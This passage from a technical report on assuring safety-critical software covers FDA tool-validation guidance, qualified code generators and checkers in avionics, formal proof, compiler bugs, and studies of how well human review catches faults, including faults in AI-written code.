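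FDA's current advice on meeting this duty is *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). FDA issued it on 3 February 2026, the day after the new regulation took effect, and it replaced a version from September 2025. It is not binding, and a manufacturer may use another approach that meets the regulation.

The guidance also replaces the section on production equipment and quality-system software in the agency's older *General Principles of Software Validation*. The rest of that document is still in effect and remains the agency's reference for validating the software inside devices. It states that testing alone is often not enough to establish that software is fit for use, and encourages manufacturers to focus on preventing defects.

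Under the 2026 guidance, the manufacturer first identifies what each function of a program is for, then asks whether a failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. If so, the function has a "high process risk", and the amount of evidence should reflect the possible harm to patients. Otherwise, the amount of evidence should reflect only the risk to the production process or quality system.

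Human checking can change a system's risk rating. In one of the FDA's examples, a stock system orders materials for production and a qualified person inspects them before use. The risk is intermediate because the inspector would probably catch the wrong material. In a second example, the system also inspects the materials without human review, and the risk is high. This is similar to the ISO 26262 criterion of whether a later step would detect a tool's error.

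For high-risk functions, manufacturers may want scripted tests, with steps and expected results written in advance. Unscripted testing may be enough for other functions, and a vendor assessment may be enough for some low-risk ones. The agency advises against collecting more evidence than the risk warrants and prefers system logs to screenshots. Its sample records for scripted tests include independent review and approval of the test plan, but only "when appropriate".

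### Tools that write or test device code

The guidance does not directly cover the tools that matter most to the pump's software. It gives no recommendations on verifying or validating device software and refers readers to *General Principles* for that. It mentions development and testing tools only when they are used on production or quality-system software. The same condition applies to artificial intelligence tools, so the guidance covers a program that sorts customer complaints but not one that writes the limiter.

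The safer reading is that such tools need validation. Verifying a design is part of the quality system, so a tool that automates this work is hard to distinguish from other quality-system software under ISO 13485. Manufacturers can borrow a validation method from the guidance. A tool that writes device code raises a further problem because its output runs in the device. IEC 62304's requirements for verifying that output apply whether or not anyone has validated the tool.

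The FDA's examples are not entirely consistent about testing tools. The agency classes development tools that test quality-system software as supporting software, which manufacturers must validate, though usually with less effort. But it exempts a debugger on the grounds that the tool is not part of production or the quality system. In another example, a tool simulates peak load on a storage system, and the results become part of the validation evidence. The agency recommends only a "least-burdensome approach" to ensuring that this tool works.

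That model seems too relaxed for a tool whose report replaces a person's judgement about device code. If the load tool is wrong, the storage system may slow down and somebody will notice, but if a test tool wrongly passes the limiter, nobody has a reason to check it again.

### A test tool for the pump

Suppose the pump's manufacturer buys a tool that runs several hundred test scripts every night on the pump's control board. The tool compares each motor command with the expected value and reports a pass or a fail, and engineers look only at the failures.

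The tool ignores differences of less than 0.1 per cent, which is reasonable for measured flow but too loose for whole-number commands. The programmer has typed 500 instead of 5000 in the limiter's comparison, so the faulty code outputs 5000 for all three requests in the scripts: 4999, 5000 and 5001. Only the first result is wrong, and the tool passes it because the error is one unit, or 0.02 per cent. A nurse who asks for 2 millilitres an hour, a request of 1000, will get 10 millilitres an hour.

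By analogy with the FDA's criteria, this use has a high process risk, because the tool determines, with almost no human review, whether the software is acceptable. Having an engineer read every result would lower the rating, but someone scanning hundreds of lines could easily overlook a 5000 next to a 4999.

The engineers could validate the tool better by running it on deliberately faulty software. They could plant the 500, replace "and" with "or", disconnect the control board and load an old version of the program. The tool should report a problem every time. The planted 500 would reveal the tolerance setting, which the engineers could then set to zero for motor commands before repeating the trial.

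The manufacturer might then keep the following evidence.

| Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|
| The tool's name in the development plan | IEC 62304, class C |
| The tool's version and settings, including the zero tolerance | IEC 62304 requires test records to list tools and test configurations; control of the settings follows most clearly if the tool could affect the device's software |
| An evaluation of whether the scripts and expected values are adequate | IEC 62304 |
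| Results for each run, with the software version, the date and the person responsible | IEC 62304 |
| The intended use of the tool, the risk analysis, the planted-fault trials, the problems found and a signed conclusion | ISO 13485 requires validation; the contents follow the FDA's guidance by analogy |
| The chosen level of independence for those who verify the limiter, and the reason for choosing the tool | IEC 60601-1 requires the plan to cover both subjects; the written reason is good practice |

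Much of this resembles the evidence for TQL-5 in aviation, but the pump's manufacturer uses its own estimate of the risk to decide how much evidence is needed. If that estimate is careless, the file could contain every item in the table and still lack a trial that would reveal the tolerance.

When the vendor releases a new version, the manufacturer has to decide how much of the validation to repeat, again in proportion to the risk. The planted-fault trials are easy to rerun, so there is little reason to skip them.

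### The draft second edition

According to NSF, the draft second edition would merge classes B and C into one level. In the current edition, six subclauses apply only to class C. One covers the planning of standards, methods and tools, one covers the separation of software items, three cover detailed design, and one covers additional acceptance criteria for units.

If the committee merges the classes, it will have to decide what happens to all six. If it keeps them, manufacturers of class B software will have to write detailed designs and name their tools in the plan. If it drops them, the pump's limiter could lose the document that a reviewer would compare it with. Merging the classes would not by itself introduce independent review or tool qualification, since class C requires neither today.

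## Generators, checkers and proofs that have replaced review or testing

Aircraft were flying with machine-generated code long before language models could program. Engineers at Airbus and elsewhere drew control software as diagrams, and a program translated the diagrams into C. Whether a person then had to read the C depended on what other evidence the project had. The project could qualify the generator, check each piece of generated code with a second tool, or prove that the code met its requirements.

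DO-178C is neutral about techniques, which its supplements cover. DO-331 covers model-based development, in which diagrams replace some written requirements, and DO-333 covers formal methods. According to Pothon, a supplement specifies which objectives a project must add, change or drop when it uses the technique.

### A generator that replaces code review

Ansys sells SCADE Suite, a program for designing control software as diagrams, and KCG, the code generator that turns the diagrams into C. Under DO-331, a SCADE diagram can serve as the low-level requirements and the architecture, so engineers don't have to write those as text.

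For the rudder limiter, an engineer would draw a diagram in which one block compares the request with 5000, an "and" block combines the result with the flight signal, and a switch selects either the request or 5000. Before KCG generates code, its checker examines the diagram for mismatched types, uninitialized values, and values that depend on themselves within a single computing cycle. It can't detect a wrong limit, such as 500 instead of 5000, so colleagues review the diagram against the high-level requirement, and engineers run it on a workstation with test cases derived from that requirement. KCG then generates the C code, which nobody needs to review.

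Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023) explains how a project meets each objective this way. The main divisions of labour are as follows.

| Item | What people still do | What tools do |
|---|---|---|
| High-level requirements | Review them for all seven objectives | Little |
| Diagram | Review it against the high-level requirements; review the test cases and the numerical algorithms | Check its form, simulate it, measure how much of it the tests exercise |
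| C source code | Check the generator's log for errors; review the connections to hand-written code | KCG's qualification covers all six source-code objectives |
| Running time, memory use and overflow | Analyse them for the actual target computer | Support the analysis |
| Object code | Examine the compiling and linking records; explain failed tests | Run the tests on the target |

The second person who would have compared the code with its low-level requirements reads the diagram instead.

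Ansys develops KCG to TQL-1, the most demanding level. According to AdaCore's *TQL 1 Qualification of a Model Based Code Generator* (2016), the operational requirements of a tool at that level must define every rule for translating the model into source code, and the generated code must contain no unintended function. A developer can define every rule only if each symbol in the diagram has one exact meaning. The C code that KCG generates has no recursion, unbounded loops, pointer arithmetic or run-time memory allocation.

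The evidence applies to an identified version of the generator, with its conditions of use and unresolved defects listed. Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software with ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C* points out, in its account of the same generator, that users may not edit the generated code. If a programmer changed one number by hand, the qualification would no longer cover the file.

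Since 2007, development tools have been qualified by both of the routes Kornecki described, disclosing the tool's design and building the tool in-house. Ansys lets certification authorities visit its premises to audit the design, source code and tests of its code generator, KCG. Thales wrote its own generator, which turns a structured data file into source code for a Level B avionics system, and qualified it at TQL-2, according to Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017).

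Qualification can also spare a project from measuring structural coverage on the generated C code. Ansys has a separate tool, qualified at TQL-4, that measures how thoroughly the tests exercise the diagram. Ansys argues that KCG preserves coverage, so tests that achieve the diagram's counterpart of MC/DC also achieve MC/DC on the generated code. DO-331 allows this substitution under certain conditions, chiefly that the two kinds of coverage have the same properties.

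This approach relies heavily on the generator being correct. In hand-written code, coverage analysis would expose the debugging line that reacts to a request of 7777. If KCG inserted such a line, it would not appear in the diagram, and nobody would be reading the C or measuring its coverage. A test on the target would reveal it only if the test used 7777. The TQL-1 evidence has to make such an insertion very unlikely, because it now takes the place of both code review and coverage analysis of the C.

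The claimed savings are large. On a scale where Level E software costs 100, Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* puts Level A software at 350 or more without SCADE and 175 with it, and Level C software at 150 without it and 120 with it. These are the vendor's figures, but a larger saving at Level A is plausible because that level requires the most review and testing.

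None of this protects against a wrong requirement. If the high-level requirement gives 12 degrees instead of 10, the diagram, the simulation and the C code will all use the same wrong limit of 6000.

### A second tool that inspects the code

MathWorks makes Simulink, another program for drawing control software. Its code generator, Embedded Coder, can stay unqualified if the company's qualified checker, Simulink Code Inspector, compares the generated C with the diagram.

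In the procedure that MathWorks' *Qualified Code Verification* (2017) describes, a compatibility check first confirms that the diagram uses only the part of Simulink that the inspector supports. After Embedded Coder has written the C, the inspector compares the code with the diagram in both directions. It checks that every element of the diagram that should have code has correct code, then that every piece of code corresponds to an element of the diagram. For the limiter, the first comparison would expose a 500 where the diagram has 5000, and the second would expose the line that reacts to 7777. MathWorks' *What can Simulink Code Inspector do for you?* (2014) recommends the second comparison because rerunning the tests on the target processor does not necessarily prove that the code contains nothing unintended.

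*DO-178C Workflow with Qualified Code Generation*, a poster by MathWorks engineer Ramirez Perez (2018), matches the inspector to five of the six source-code objectives. The sixth, conformance to coding standards, needs another tool. According to the poster, a qualified inspector eliminates or reduces manual code review, just as a qualified generator would. People must still review the requirements and the diagram, and explain every mismatch in the inspector's report.

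Because the project relies on the inspector, the inspector's version is the one that matters for qualification. MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* supplies test cases and documents for specific versions, but the company stresses that the kit does not "prequalify" anything, so each project still has to qualify the inspector. A project can adopt a new version of the generator without qualifying it, as long as the inspector can handle the code that version generates.

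The arrangement fails if both programs contain the same error. MathWorks states that it implemented the inspector completely independently of Embedded Coder, and according to its current product page, *Simulink Code Inspector*, the inspector builds its own representation of the diagram. This independence should prevent most shared programming errors. It is less clear whether it would prevent errors caused by an ambiguity in the company's description of a Simulink block, since both development teams presumably worked from that description.

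### Proving each translation correct

In translation validation, each time a generator or compiler runs, a separate tool tries to prove that the output behaves exactly like the input. This goes further than matching the parts of a diagram to the parts of a program. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents such a tool for Copilot, a language that NASA uses for monitors. A monitor is a small program that watches a vehicle while it operates and raises an alarm when something is wrong.

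Suppose an engineer wants a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the aircraft is in flight and the rudder command exceeds 5000. The engineer writes that condition in Copilot, and the Copilot compiler generates a C function that runs at every time step and calls an alarm routine when the condition holds.

1. It translates the Copilot condition into a logical formula.
2. An ordinary compiler, Clang, turns the C into a lower-level form. A program called Crucible executes that form with symbols that stand for any possible input, and so produces formulas for what the C does.
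3. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make a formula true, looks for an input on which the two versions differ. If it establishes that none exists, they are equivalent.

If the generator had written 500 instead of 5000, the solver could find that a command of 1000 sets off the alarm in the C code but not in the Copilot specification. A tester would have to think of trying such a value. But if the engineer had typed 500 in the Copilot condition by mistake, the two versions would agree and the proof would succeed. Scott and colleagues therefore treat whether a monitor enforces the intended property as a separate problem, for which Copilot has other tools.

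Many monitors also need to store earlier inputs, which makes the proof harder because the monitor may run for any number of steps. The paper's example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on when the average is below 18 degrees and off when it is above 21. In Copilot, the temperatures form an endless sequence *s*. The C program keeps only the last five in a ring buffer, an array in which each new temperature overwrites the oldest.

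The verifier handles this with a bisimulation, a relation between the states of two systems that holds at the start and survives every step. At step *n*, with the buffer's current position at *idx*, the states of the thermostat correspond if

*s*(*n* + *i*) = *buffer*[(*idx* + *i*) mod 5], for *i* = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

The two versions will always behave alike if they correspond at the start and if any step from corresponding states triggers the same actions and leads to corresponding states, so the solver never has to analyze an endless run. For the thermostat, it proves five small statements about the starting values and 44 about a single step. Ten of the 44 compare stored values, 30 confirm that the program stays within the array's bounds, and four concern the heating commands.

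Scott and colleagues ran the verifier on examples from Copilot's own test suite and found bugs in the generator. They cite eight. Two allowed unsafe use of memory, four produced incorrect C, and two gave an operation different meanings in Copilot and in C. One of these mismatches was in the sign function, which returned 1 for zero in C, where Copilot specifies 0. Some of the bugs produced C that would not compile, so a user would soon have noticed them. The memory errors were more dangerous, and Scott and colleagues doubt that the project's randomised testing would have caught some of them. The developers have fixed all eight.

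The verifier took just under a year to build and has 1,854 lines of code, plus 871 added to an existing library. This is much less work than the multi-year projects that have proved whole compilers correct, but it leaves users with more components to trust. Errors in Clang, in Crucible's account of the compiled code, or in the formulas for Copilot's own operations could invalidate a proof. The verifier also compiles the C with optimisation switched off, so users who turn optimisation on for the flight version rely on the compiler to preserve the proved behaviour.

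The verifier is also weak on arithmetic with fractions. By default, it checks only that both versions apply the same operations in the same order, without computing the results. It therefore fails to prove some correct programs, which programmers then have to rewrite. Users can also declare assumptions, such as that an input never reaches the largest possible integer. The verifier accepts these assumptions, so somebody must make sure that the rest of the system satisfies them.

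NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors verified this way on drones. One application warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The case for flying them safely included the proof, tests, and measurements of time, memory use and crashes. These were experimental flights under NASA's own software rules, so they don't show that a civil authority would grant certification credit for the proof. Scott and colleagues have added a setting that prints each proved statement with a description of what it shows, and they say work to make the evidence acceptable to human auditors is still in progress.

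### Airbus's unit proofs

Civil aviation has accepted proof in place of testing since before DO-333 existed. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, by Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, reports that Airbus introduced proof for a critical application on the A380 and used it to replace the unit tests that compare each small piece of code with its low-level requirements. The rest of the development process hardly changed. Military Embedded Systems reports that DO-333 documents the case.

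*Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes the method, which Airbus has used industrially since 2002. During detailed design, engineers write the low-level requirements in the logical language of a tool called Caveat. A programmer then writes the C code. Caveat works backwards through each function from the required result to compute what must be true before the function runs for the code to deliver that result. A theorem prover tries to show that this condition always holds, and an engineer guides the proof by hand if the prover cannot finish.

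A limiter written in C must set the command to 5000 if the aircraft is in flight and the request exceeds 5000, and to the request otherwise. If the programmer types 500 instead of 5000 in the comparison, the code sets the command to 5000 for any in-flight request above 500. A request of 1000 then produces a command of 5000 instead of 1000, so the proof fails. The three tests that achieved complete MC/DC on the same faulty code all passed.

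The proof covers only what the requirement states. If the engineer had written just that the command never exceeds 5000 in flight, the faulty code would have satisfied the requirement. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017), a talk on work with Airbus, lists "complete behaviours" as the counterpart of a test plan. Structural coverage, DO-178C's usual measure of completeness, doesn't apply when no tests are run. AdaCore's *Testing or Formal Verification*, which draws on experience at Airbus and Dassault Aviation, explains that the standard sets alternative objectives for this case.

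With unit proof, someone still has to read the logical formula and confirm that it means the same as the high-level requirement, which takes skills that not every reviewer has. Each proof covers one function and uses simplified stand-ins for the functions that it calls. If the limiter's author misunderstands what another function returns, the separate proofs may all still succeed. Souyris and colleagues describe research on proving groups of functions together to catch such mistakes.

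Whether the method is practical depends on how much manual work it needs. Correnson's title refers to the share of proofs that Frama-C, Caveat's successor, completes automatically, which the collaboration raised from 80% to 99%. On a program that needs 10,000 proofs, that would cut the number needing an engineer's attention from 2,000 to 100.

Scott and colleagues find few examples of successful formal-methods deployments in safety-critical practice. They refer readers to Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Certification Case Studies* (2014), from a NASA symposium, for certification issues.

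### Searching for run-time errors

A program can satisfy every written requirement and still divide by zero or overflow. Airbus used to guard against such errors with design rules, tests and source-code reviews. When Souyris and colleagues wrote their paper, Airbus was preparing to use a tool called Astrée to prove that a complete program has no such errors.

Astrée uses abstract interpretation, so it works with the range of values each variable could have. It would raise an alarm for the version of the limiter that stores the sum of three inputs in 16 bits, because the sum can reach 45000, above the maximum of 32767.

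The alarm could also be false, for example if the aircraft's design ensures that no two of the inputs are ever large together but the analysis has lost that information. Engineers must investigate each alarm, so thousands of false ones would make the tool useless. Astrée's developers therefore specialised it for one family of programs, the control software that SCADE and its predecessor generate. Souyris and colleagues report that it gives almost no false alarms on these programs and can analyse 500,000 lines of code within an industrial schedule. Code in a different style could produce many more alarms.

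If Astrée raises no alarms, the program will not fail in the ways Astrée covers. The limiter might still not limit anything, since a version with 500 in the comparison also runs without error.

Airbus also computes worst-case running times and memory use with tools that analyse the binary program, and it qualified them for this purpose under the older DO-178B. One tool includes a model of the target processor, and its estimates err on the high side. *Formalise to automate*, a later Airbus paper, describes a revision of all the company's design and verification processes, in which engineers write every design document in a language with a precise syntax and meaning so that programs can do more of the later work.

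### Compilers and the limits of source-code proof

Engineers can leave a compiler unqualified because they test its output, but a Caveat proof covers only the C source code. Tests based on the high-level requirements still run on the object code, but the proofs have replaced the low-level tests of each function. Souyris and colleagues warn that a compiler bug could invalidate the proof's results. As a remedy, they consider either a compiler that its developers have proved correct once and for all or a translation validator that checks each compiled program.

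Compiler bugs are common enough to matter. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) present Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the rest was almost certainly wrong.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, which were reported to 11 development teams. GCC and LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers, accounted for 79 and 202 of them, and GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler tested, including several routinely used for safety-critical embedded systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, one version of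 GCC miscompiled a function so that it evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

Switching off optimisation, a common precaution, helped but did not prevent every bug. Yang and colleagues found four bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared with optimisation off, and 11 of those 23 produced wrong code. They never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test, which supports the practice of running important tests with a second compiler, at least when the two don't share components.

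Some engineers doubt that compiler bugs found with random programs matter much. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) reports their argument that a compiler's own tests and its many users will probably expose the serious bugs, and that the remaining ones may be triggered only by code that nobody writes. Others regard any bug that produces wrong code as a serious latent danger. The doubters' argument is reasonable for ordinary software but weaker for aircraft software. It is weaker still for generated code, because Yang and colleagues warn that automatic generation can lead a project to use parts of the compiler that its developers test less well.

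Ansys addresses this with a test suite for the user's compiler. The suite contains every elementary C construct that KCG can generate and some combinations of them. The project compiles the suite and runs it on its own target. Yang and colleagues consider fixed test suites inadequate for compilers in general, but a fixed suite is much more convincing here because KCG uses only a small subset of C. Users must still check that their own code is no more complex than the samples.

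To prevent compilation errors at their source, CompCert's developers wrote a machine-checked proof that most of the compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Csmith still found wrong-code bugs in CompCert, but only in parts that the proof didn't cover. Six were in the front end, which interprets the C before the verified part begins, and the main developer responded partly by extending the proof. After that, about six CPU-years of testing on the version under development in early 2011 found no wrong-code errors, a result that no other compiler in the study matched.

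Two further CompCert bugs arose because the proof relied on a description of the PowerPC processor that left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The compiler could therefore produce an instruction that the processor cannot represent. The assembler, the unverified program that runs next, rejected it.

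## Evidence on how well human review and the standards work

The harm done when people stop reading source code depends on how many of the faults they were catching would have got past every later check. Few companies publish the figures needed to estimate this for safety-critical software, but Rolls-Royce engineers have published some for engine controls.

### How many faults readers find

In *How Cost Effective is your V&V?*, Pickard and Nolan (2013) classified software problem reports from electronic controls for gas turbine engines. For each problem, they recorded the stage where it was found and the stage where it should have been found. The table regroups their figures, which are percentages of all the problems reported.

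| Where the mistake belonged | Share of all problems | Caught by its own review | Caught by a later review | Caught by tests | Found in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 61.3 | 36 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 0.5 |
| Design | 17.1 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| Code | 11.6 | 5.7 | – | 5.8 | 0.0 |

The remaining tenth were problems for tests or service experience to find.

Pickard and Nolan rate code review as 67% effective. They divide the number of problems the review found by the total of those problems and the ones it should have found but missed. The problems found include requirements and design mistakes that earlier reviews had missed. Counting only coding mistakes, reviewers caught 5.7 out of 11.6, or about half.

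The Rolls-Royce reviewers might well have missed a 500 typed instead of 5000. But tests caught almost all the coding mistakes that the reviewers missed, and the share that reached service rounds to zero. Mistakes in requirements were five times as common as mistakes in code, and some reached service.

The figures are limited because they rely on judgments about which stage should have found each problem, and they omit problems that are still undiscovered.

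A British study of military avionics has the second weakness too. In *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003), an engineer at the defence company QinetiQ reports that code walkthroughs by independent readers found about 60% of all the anomalies that any method found. He concludes that walkthroughs find "up to 60 percent of the errors present", but the data can't support this because they exclude errors that every method missed. Only about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications, so most of those the readers found had none.

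### Reading speed and independence

Reviewers find fewer defects when they read faster. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers reviewed their own work and recorded the defects. At 200 lines an hour or less, the developers found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two thirds of those in their designs. Speed still had an effect after the researchers controlled for the developers' ability. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which uses data from courses in the same method, reports a lower figure for designs, 53%.

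The amount of code reviewed in one sitting also seems to matter. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, defects found per line dropped sharply when a review covered more than 200 lines. The data come from a vendor of review tools, and large changes may differ from small ones in other ways, but it is plausible that reviewers find fewer defects per line when they review more code at once.

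At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 2,500 hours to read a 500,000-line program, which is well over a year of full-time work. A code model can write 200 lines in a minute or two. If a company gives the same reviewers ten times as much code, it weakens the check, even if every review record is still complete.

None of these figures shows whether a second person reviews code better than its author. Developers in Kemerer and Paulk's study found over half the defects in their own code, and independent readers in German's study found about 60% of the known anomalies, but the two studies used different programs and counted differently.

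Two older studies compared projects with and without independent verification, with conflicting results. In *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), a NASA-funded study, two groups built a product from the same requirements, and only one had an independent verification team. The group with the team found errors earlier, fixed them faster and produced a substantially more robust program. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* compares two flight-dynamics projects at the Software Engineering Laboratory that used independent verification with two similar past projects that did not. Independent verification improved neither the process nor the product.

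The first study is the better comparison because both groups worked from the same requirements, but the group with a verification team also had more people looking for faults. To measure the effect of independence alone, researchers would have to give the same code to the programmers who wrote it and to outsiders, allow both groups the same time to read it, and count the faults each group missed. No such result has been published, although DO-178C requires independence for 25 verification objectives at Level A.

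### People reviewing AI-written code

Most recent studies of AI-written code examine how people treat it, and few measure how many of its faults people find. None of the studies described here used safety-critical software.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) that AI agents wrote for public projects on GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed most of the rest, and a person took part in reviewing about 16% of the total.

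When Duma and colleagues compared only projects that received both AI-written and human-written changes, they found that people took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones. On AI-written changes, however, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. The remaining comments include many that only say "thanks" or approve the change, so even the 30% overstates how often somebody examined the code.

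*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61% said they demand more evidence for AI-written changes. If doubts remained, 19% said they would block a change written by a human, compared with 44% for one written by AI. These answers are self-reported, and people may behave differently under deadline.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they read four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a sign of thoroughness, hardly changed. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't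 score whether participants found them.

Labels showing who wrote a patch can also distort reviewers' judgement. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches, both written by language models, for each of four real security flaws. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one of the two. Most participants ignored this, but some switched to the patch labelled as human, and a few said they did so because of the label.

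An experiment by Singh and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, comes closest to measuring what a safety engineer needs to know. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision that was either correct or incorrect. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. For a reviewer of flight software, this suggests that the size and structure of model-written code may matter more than knowing that a model wrote it.

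Giving the reviewer an AI assistant doesn't necessarily help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The experts found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

### What aviation's safety record can prove

Code review is only one part of DO-178C, so its weaknesses may not matter if the standard as a whole produces safe software. The record looks impressive. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) noted that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft carrying passengers to software failure.

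The record depends on what counts as a "failure". Daniels' example of a typical software-related incident is a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The braking logic required signs of a firm landing, which were absent for several seconds as the aircraft touched down on a wet runway in a shifting wind. Two people died and the aircraft was destroyed. The accident doesn't count against the record because the software had done what its requirements specified.

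In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway accept that aviation software has a good record but deny that this shows the standard works. Careful developers might comply with a standard and also build safe software, without compliance being what makes the software safe. At a workshop Graydon and Holloway organised in 2014, some participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

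Nobody has measured the correlation properly either. Doing so is hard because companies have used several versions of the standard, some assessors are reputedly more lenient than others, and the worst failures are too rare for their rate to be estimated directly. If a program runs for *N* hours without a failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*N* per hour. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure associated with Level A, would take about three billion hours without failure, under conditions like those the program will meet in future.

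That last condition is a problem for any new way of working. Graydon and Holloway point out that a standard might suit past systems better than newer ones with more complex software or more autonomy. The record comes from software that people wrote and, at the higher levels, also read.

Direct evidence about the software levels is scarce and disputed. German found no significant difference between Levels A and B in the rate of anomalies that static analysis revealed, a finding Daniels quoted in 2014. Daniels had worked on the analysis of the C-130J transport aircraft, and in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), a mailing-list post, he called QinetiQ's conclusions flawed. He said that, because the schedule was tight, the analysts had examined most of the code before it completed the DO-178B process. If he is right, the comparison provides very little evidence about the extra verification at Level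 A.

In *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023) give three conditions for compliance at Level B to support the claim that software meets its system requirements. Qualified people must have assessed compliance, their assessment must be enough to show that the project met the objectives, and meeting the objectives must ensure adequate quality. An auditor can investigate the first two conditions, but the third is the point in dispute. If all three hold, McCardel and colleagues consider the claim "very likely", but they note that people still sometimes find defects in software built to DO-178C.

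### Ways to test a standard

Researchers first need to decide what it means for a standard to work. Graydon and Holloway discuss several possibilities. A standard might limit uncertainty about how software will behave, prevent particular known mistakes, make developers more competent or keep incompetent ones out, or give certifiers leverage to demand a safer design. A standard could fail by one of these measures and succeed by another. The text of DO-178C contains no claim precise enough to test.

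They then describe four strategies.

| Strategy | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the overall effect | Compare the faults found in service in software built to different standards | Serious failures are rare, the industries differ in other ways, and companies may withhold data |
| Assess each part | Plant faults in code and count how many the inspectors find | A check may be worth more or less in combination with others |
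| Test a necessary condition | Survey assessors to see whether they interpret an objective the same way | The result can expose a flaw but can't show that the standard works |
| Look at past problems | See whether missed deadlines become rarer after a new rule about timing | New techniques may fail in new ways |

Researchers can easily obtain and study the text of DO-178C, but companies interpret it differently. Studying how companies apply it would capture those differences, but requires their private records. A third option is to study a "recipe", meaning a particular combination of methods such as requirement reviews, a restricted programming language and tests that achieve MC/DC. Recipes suit the question of reading less code, because a researcher can compare two that differ only in whether a person reads the source.

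Daniels proposed a feasible experiment to test the levels. One team would verify an existing open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to Level D. A second would verify it to Level C and then do the additional work for Levels B and A in turn. Researchers would count the defects found at each step and measure the effort spent. A version for code review could record which defects only the reviewers found. The experiment would measure correctness but not whether the requirements were safe.

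### Two kinds of error in the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a flight-control function called MCAS. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle was too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

In October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which also crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

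The investigators traced the problem to what Boeing had designed MCAS to do. Indonesia's accident investigation agency, the KNKT, concluded in its 2019 final report that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which made it vulnerable to a false reading. The same year, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's safety assessment, which had rated unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two grades below catastrophic, because Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond correctly. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that caused it on the accident flights and also set off several other alarms.

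Code that used one sensor, as its requirement specified, would have passed review, tests and proof, just as the rudder limiter would if its requirement gave 12 degrees instead of 10. A qualified code generator wouldn't have helped either. The safety assessment of the whole aircraft, which lies outside DO-178C, determines whether one sensor is enough.

The remedy was also mostly a change in requirements. Before the FAA let the aircraft fly again in 2020, it required software that compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and lets the pilots overcome it with the control column.

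The MAX also had an error of the other kind, in which the product didn't do what Boeing required. Boeing intended every aircraft to display a warning when the two angle sensors disagreed, but the display software did so only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. Reviews and requirements-based tests are meant to find such mismatches. The KNKT listed the missing warning as a contributing factor because the warning could have helped mechanics identify the bad sensor before the last flight.

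### What reading contributes beyond the comparison

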